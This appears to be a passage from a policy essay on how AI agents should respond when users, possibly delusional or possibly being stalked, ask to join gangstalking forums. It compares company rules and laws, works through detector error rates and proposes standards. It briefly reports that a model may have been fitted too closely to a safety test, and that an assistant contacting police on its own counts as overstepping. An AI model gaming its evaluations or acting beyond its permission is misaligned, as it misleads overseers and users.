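| Respond as a clinician | May get help with fear and sleep | May face questions about her mental health when she needs a safety plan |

Connecting her to the group she asked for probably serves her worst, because it is the wrong group. Many targeted individuals think the police are part of the conspiracy, so they might persuade her that reporting her former husband is pointless. If the agent's introductory post named her city and described the men outside her office, her former husband could read it too.

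The agent could avoid much of this by asking whether she recognises any of the people. The question takes a few seconds and doesn't insult anyone, but it won't always distinguish delusions from real stalking, because some people with delusions name a neighbour and some real stalkers hide who they are.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, includes a similar situation. A user writes that someone is hanging around outside their home late at night and won't leave. OpenAI prefers a reply in which the assistant advises calling the emergency services. It rejects one in which the assistant contacts the police itself, and labels it "Overstepping". The assistant doesn't question whether anyone is outside in either reply. Taking the user's word is sensible for both users in the table, since one mistaken call does little harm. It works less well when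 a user has made ten reports in two weeks, each about a different stranger.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI ranks the rules in its Model Spec by authority. Users can change user-level rules but can't override root-level ones. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since the October 2025 version. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it added principles for teenagers in December 2025 and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises in August 2026. The notes on these updates don't mention a rule about recommending groups, and the October version doesn't appear to have one.

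That version gives some support to all four approaches. OpenAI defends people's freedom to "have, hear, and discuss ideas" and tells the assistant to refuse only when its rules require it, which supports serving the request. OpenAI also asks the assistant to give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", which supports informing the user.

OpenAI's root-level rule on delusions and mania follows the clinician's approach. The assistant should acknowledge how the user feels without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might cause distress. In one example, a user says that television newscasters can read their thoughts, but doesn't seem upset. The preferred reply mentions coincidence and asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related, much as a therapist might. In the next example, a stressed user asks why the newscasters may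 be targeting them. The assistant declines to supply reasons and suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. OpenAI marks the earlier, exploratory reply as flawed in this case because it ignores the distress. The belief is nearly the same in both examples, so the preferred replies differ mostly because of the user's distress.

OpenAI comes closest to protecting the user in an example about mania. A user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day, to "connect the final dots". The preferred reply recommends rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one, and lists no flights. OpenAI therefore accepts that an assistant may withhold a legal and usually harmless service because of the user's apparent state. An agent could withhold an introduction to a forum for the same reason, but a request for a group may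 not contain signs as obvious as those in the Iceland message.

In another root-level rule, OpenAI tells the assistant to support the user's real-world connections with other people and not to replace them. This makes sense for someone who talks only to a chatbot. But the rule doesn't distinguish members of a gangstalking forum from the user's family, so it could wrongly lead the assistant to encourage ties to the forum.

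The Spec also restricts how an assistant can protect or argue with someone. OpenAI treats concealing relevant facts and selectively omitting viewpoints as ways of steering the user, so an assistant that found the forum but didn't mention it would probably break a rule. Saying openly that it won't sign the user up would be more honest. The assistant may also explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but by default it shouldn't try to persuade the user. It can argue if asked, as in the example "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." Users would therefore have to ask for the kind of conversation that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and few convinced believers are likely to do so.

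OpenAI's rules for agents address joining a group more directly than choosing one. The agent and the user must agree on what the agent may do, what it may spend or share, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI lists sending emails and changing external documents as side effects to keep to a minimum, and posting on a forum would presumably count too. The agent should also consider whether a recipient is trustworthy before sending private information. These rules would prevent an agent from joining a forum on its own initiative. In the example, though, the user has already told the agent to join, so it could follow the rules on permission and still introduce the user to a group that made them worse.

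### Other companies and the law

Anthropic generally prefers to train Claude's judgement than to give it detailed rules. The constitution it published in January 2026 asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing and to respect their choices. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine the full range of people who might send a message and choose the best response across all of them. The people who send the stalking request would include some who have delusions, some who are being stalked, a few journalists and novelists, and perhaps a worried brother. This exercise is useful, but the answer depends on how many of each there are, which nobody knows. Anthropic gives no specific instructions on introducing people to groups.

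Google's published guidance is mostly about pages. Google tells the people who rate its search results to hold pages on health and safety to an especially high standard, though it accepts that first-hand experience can be valuable there. In 2022 it also began to warn people when its systems had little confidence in the results for a search. An assistant could give the same warning in a sentence when a search leads to a data void. But the guidance doesn't address what happens after someone joins a site. A forum thread may be reasonable to read even if the forum is a poor place for a frightened person to spend every evening.

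The European Union's Digital Services Act covers recommender systems. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling, and must assess risks that include serious harm to people's mental wellbeing. The version without profiling would help someone who keeps seeing suggestions based on an old worry about their phone, but would do little for someone who asks for the group outright. Legislators settled the Act's definition of a recommender system shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It refers to suggestions on a platform's own interface, so an agent that fills in a registration form on someone else's website doesn't fit it well. The Act has no rules on which lawful groups a company may recommend.

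Two early US state laws on companion chatbots focus on other dangers and do not cover introductions to groups. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services, and to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise. New York has required similar measures since November 2025. A user who is terrified of strangers but has never mentioned suicide might not trigger either state's procedure. It may also be unclear whether a general assistant used mainly for email counts as a companion.

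The letter from the attorneys general, dated 9 December 2025, covers delusions more directly. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to 16 safeguards, including safety tests before release, outside audits, public incident logs, and direct notice to users exposed to harmful outputs. They also warned that the companies might already be breaking existing laws, such as those on defective products and deceptive practices, though the letter itself isn't a law. California isn't among the signatories listed in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), although the letter gives California addresses for 11 of the 13 companies.

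The Attorneys General define a "delusional output" as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". This has little to do with what psychiatrists mean by a delusion. A wrong train time would count, but it isn't clear that a true statement about a forum's size and opening hours for new members would. The strongest argument that it would is that, by recommending the forum, the assistant implied it was suitable for someone with a stalker.

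None of the 16 safeguards concerns recommending groups, and some would be hard to apply to introducing a user to a group. For example, the attorneys general want companies to recall products whose dangerous outputs they can't stop. After withdrawing a model, a company still couldn't remove a user's posts from a forum run by someone else or take back a phone number the user had shared with other members.

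### The arithmetic of screening

If a developer restricted introductions only for users who seem ill, most of the people affected would have neither psychosis nor mania. Both conditions are rare among users, so even a good detector would flag more people without them than with them.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 700 in every million weekly ChatGPT users (0.07%) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 90% of these people and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else.

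| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| No such signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| All users | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flags, about 6%, are correct. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), a study of how earlier conversation affects models' replies to delusional beliefs, cites a figure of more than 900 million ChatGPT users. With that many users, the detector would wrongly flag about nine million people and miss 63,000 it should have flagged.

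The starting figure is uncertain. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside OpenAI has validated it, and that it doesn't show whether AI contributed to the symptoms. The assumed specificity may also be too low. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of healthy users would produce about 14 times as many flags as OpenAI's 0.07%, so if the company's estimate came straight from automatic flags, its detector must have been stricter. With a specificity of 99.9%, the number of false flags would fall to 999, but still only about 39% of all flags would be right, and a stricter detector usually misses more of the people it should find. Moore and colleagues accepted this trade-off in their study of chat logs, where they required a higher score before applying most labels for dangerous behaviour. They also said they hadn't designed their tool to detect delusional conversations in general.

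Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what the agent does with a flag. If it refuses to introduce flagged users to any group, it needlessly restricts 9,993 people and does nothing for the 70 it missed. Explaining to every user what a group is before they join takes a little of everyone's time, but it also reaches those 70 and doesn't imply that anyone is ill. Avoiding that implication is particularly important for targeted individuals, who often believe that their persecutors want them to look mentally ill.

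Some responses to a flag do little harm when the flag is wrong. In 2025, OpenAI automatically moved sensitive parts of conversations to models it considered better at handling them, according to its release notes. A healthy user moved by mistake might notice a different tone. A developer could reasonably allow many such mistakes, but should allow far fewer if a flag blocked a user's contact with other people.

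### Would repeated signals do better?

A strong objection to the argument against screening is that an assistant with memory can wait for more than one message before deciding. Suppose the detector rechecks everyone it flagged, and its errors on the two checks are independent. It would flag 567 of the 630 people it had flagged correctly, but only about 100 of the 9,993 it had flagged wrongly. About 85% of the remaining flags would be right, compared with 6% after one check.

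The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent, and they often wouldn't be. A novelist writing about a stalker will mention the stalker again tomorrow, and the woman with the former husband will mention him again too. Suppose one in ten of the people wrongly flagged set off the detector every time. Then 999 of them would remain after the second check, along with about 90 of the others. Only about a third of the remaining flags would be right. More checks wouldn't remove the 999. To remove them, the detector would have to identify why someone kept writing about being followed.

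Judging by the chat logs, conversation history would probably help with severe cases. At the rate Moore and colleagues found, 20 messages from such a user would include about three that showed delusional thinking, and a system that examined the whole conversation could detect them. But it might detect them too late, because an agent can introduce someone to a forum on the first day, before any history exists. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on OpenAI's safeguards, argues that those safeguards probably often take effect after some of the damage has occurred.

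People who ask to join a gangstalking forum are also very different from a random million users. If half of them had a persecutory delusion and the detector in the table kept the same error rates, about 99% of its flags would be correct. But it would wrongly flag more people in this group, because those without a delusion would use much the same words as those with one. If it wrongly flagged half of the people without a delusion, then out of every 100 people who asked, it would flag 45 correctly and 25 wrongly.

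Rules based on the user's request and the nature of the group make more sense than rules based on a guess about the user's diagnosis. Everyone who asks to join a forum of targeted individuals would get the same explanation, whether they are a patient, a patient's brother or a journalist. Repeated signs of possible illness can still guide how gently the assistant replies and when it suggests seeing a doctor, because mistakes there are easier to correct.

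### Standards for choosing sources

An assistant should count independent sources, not pages. If each independent report of an event doubles the odds that it happened, ten such reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while ten copies of one report only double them. On a subject such as V2K, three pages that agree may be a forum post, a video based on it, and a chatbot's summary of both, which together count as one report.

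The assistant could look for copies by searching for distinctive phrases, numbers and links that recur, then trying to find the earliest version. It would also have to check whether each writer could have known the fact independently. This takes more searching, slows the answer, and will sometimes miss copies because people paraphrase and chatbots rewrite. Applied fairly, the standard would also reduce the apparent support for some sound medical advice, since many health sites repeat the same guideline. An assistant shouldn't treat a claim as false just because it traces back to a single source. The guideline may rest on dozens of trials, and a new discovery usually starts with one report.

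The assistant should also weigh each source by the evidence behind it, so a clinical trial counts for more than a recovery story when the question is whether a drug works. If most of the evidence points one way, most of the answer should too. OpenAI already has a similar rule on proportion, but it is set at the user level, so a user can ask for one side only. For example, a novelist should be able to get the forum's point of view for a character. The root-level rule on delusions would apply to a frightened user who asked for the same thing, if the assistant recognised the situation.

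Weighing claims by evidence works badly for problems that nobody has studied yet, such as long COVID in early 2020. An assistant can reduce this problem by distinguishing claims that people have tried and failed to confirm from claims that nobody has had time to test. "Nobody knows yet" was an honest answer about long COVID at the time, but it would make V2K, a supposed weapon that transmits voices into people's heads, sound like an open question, when believers have had years to produce one.

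### Standards for recommending groups

Before recommending any group, an assistant should explain what it is. A meeting time and a note that beginners are welcome are enough for a running club, but a user considering a forum of targeted individuals needs to know that members believe organised groups are stalking them, that this belief lacks good evidence, and that strangers can read the posts. The assistant should mention anyone who sells remedies there or has another stake in members' beliefs. It should also describe how members treat doubt and medical care, which seem to be among the more useful signs of a helpful group. If the assistant has read only the group's own description, it should say so.

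OpenAI asks its models not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and a group's central belief almost certainly qualifies. But a convinced user who is told that the evidence is lacking may decide that the assistant is part of the conspiracy. Groups also change, as Facebook found when its lists went out of date within days, so the developer would have to keep checking or accept some mistakes. A mistaken description of a small patient group could put off the people it helps.

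An assistant should be more careful about suggesting a belief community than about discussing one the user has named. Refusing to discuss a forum that someone asks about by name achieves little, because they already know it exists. But a person who asks only for company may never have heard of gangstalking, so the assistant shouldn't suggest a belief community unprompted. Some people will therefore miss a group that later proves right. A person with long COVID in April 2020 might have waited longer to find other patients if an assistant had misclassified their group as a belief community.

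An agent should ask for confirmation before it joins a group, and again before it first contacts a member. The user should see the exact message, the name and email address the agent will give, and whether they can delete the post later. General permission to book restaurants or answer email shouldn't count as permission to join groups or contact their members. By default, the draft should leave out the user's address, workplace and daily routine. Omitting these details could protect a stalking victim, or someone who will later regret the post. The draft should describe what the user has noticed without claiming that an organised group is responsible.

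OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can accustom them to approving everything. An agent should therefore ask for confirmation only before actions that reveal something about the user or start a relationship with someone. If the user says no, the agent shouldn't mention the group again unless the user does.

The user's permission should also expire. OpenAI requires every agreement about what an agent may do to include a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user renews the agreement. An agent might relay a forum's replies for a week and then ask whether the user still wants them. This would give someone who had been sleeping worse since joining an easy chance to stop, though someone who had made real friends there might miss a message.

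Developers would need to test whether agents follow these rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company is adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests could also include the stalking request and record whom the agent contacts. Readers should still treat a good score with some scepticism. When OpenAI's results on one measure rose from 27% to 92%, *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* suggested that the company may have fitted the model too closely to the test. To check for this, outside researchers could test the agent with histories that the developer had never seen.

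Under these standards, the agent would ask whether the user recognised any of the people and was safe now, then suggest a charity for stalking victims and explain how to keep a record of incidents. If the user still wanted to find people who believed in an organised campaign, the agent would explain what those forums were and let the user decide. This response uses parts of all four approaches but mostly follows the informing one, because that approach does the least harm when the agent is wrong about who is asking.

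A stricter developer might let the agent describe a forum but never join it, so that users would see the site themselves before posting. This would take most people a few minutes and might prevent some regrets. But some people depend on an agent because they can't easily see a screen or use a keyboard, and a ban would keep them out of forums that everyone else could still join. For them, the agent could read several recent threads aloud, including any in which members disagree, before asking whether they want to join.
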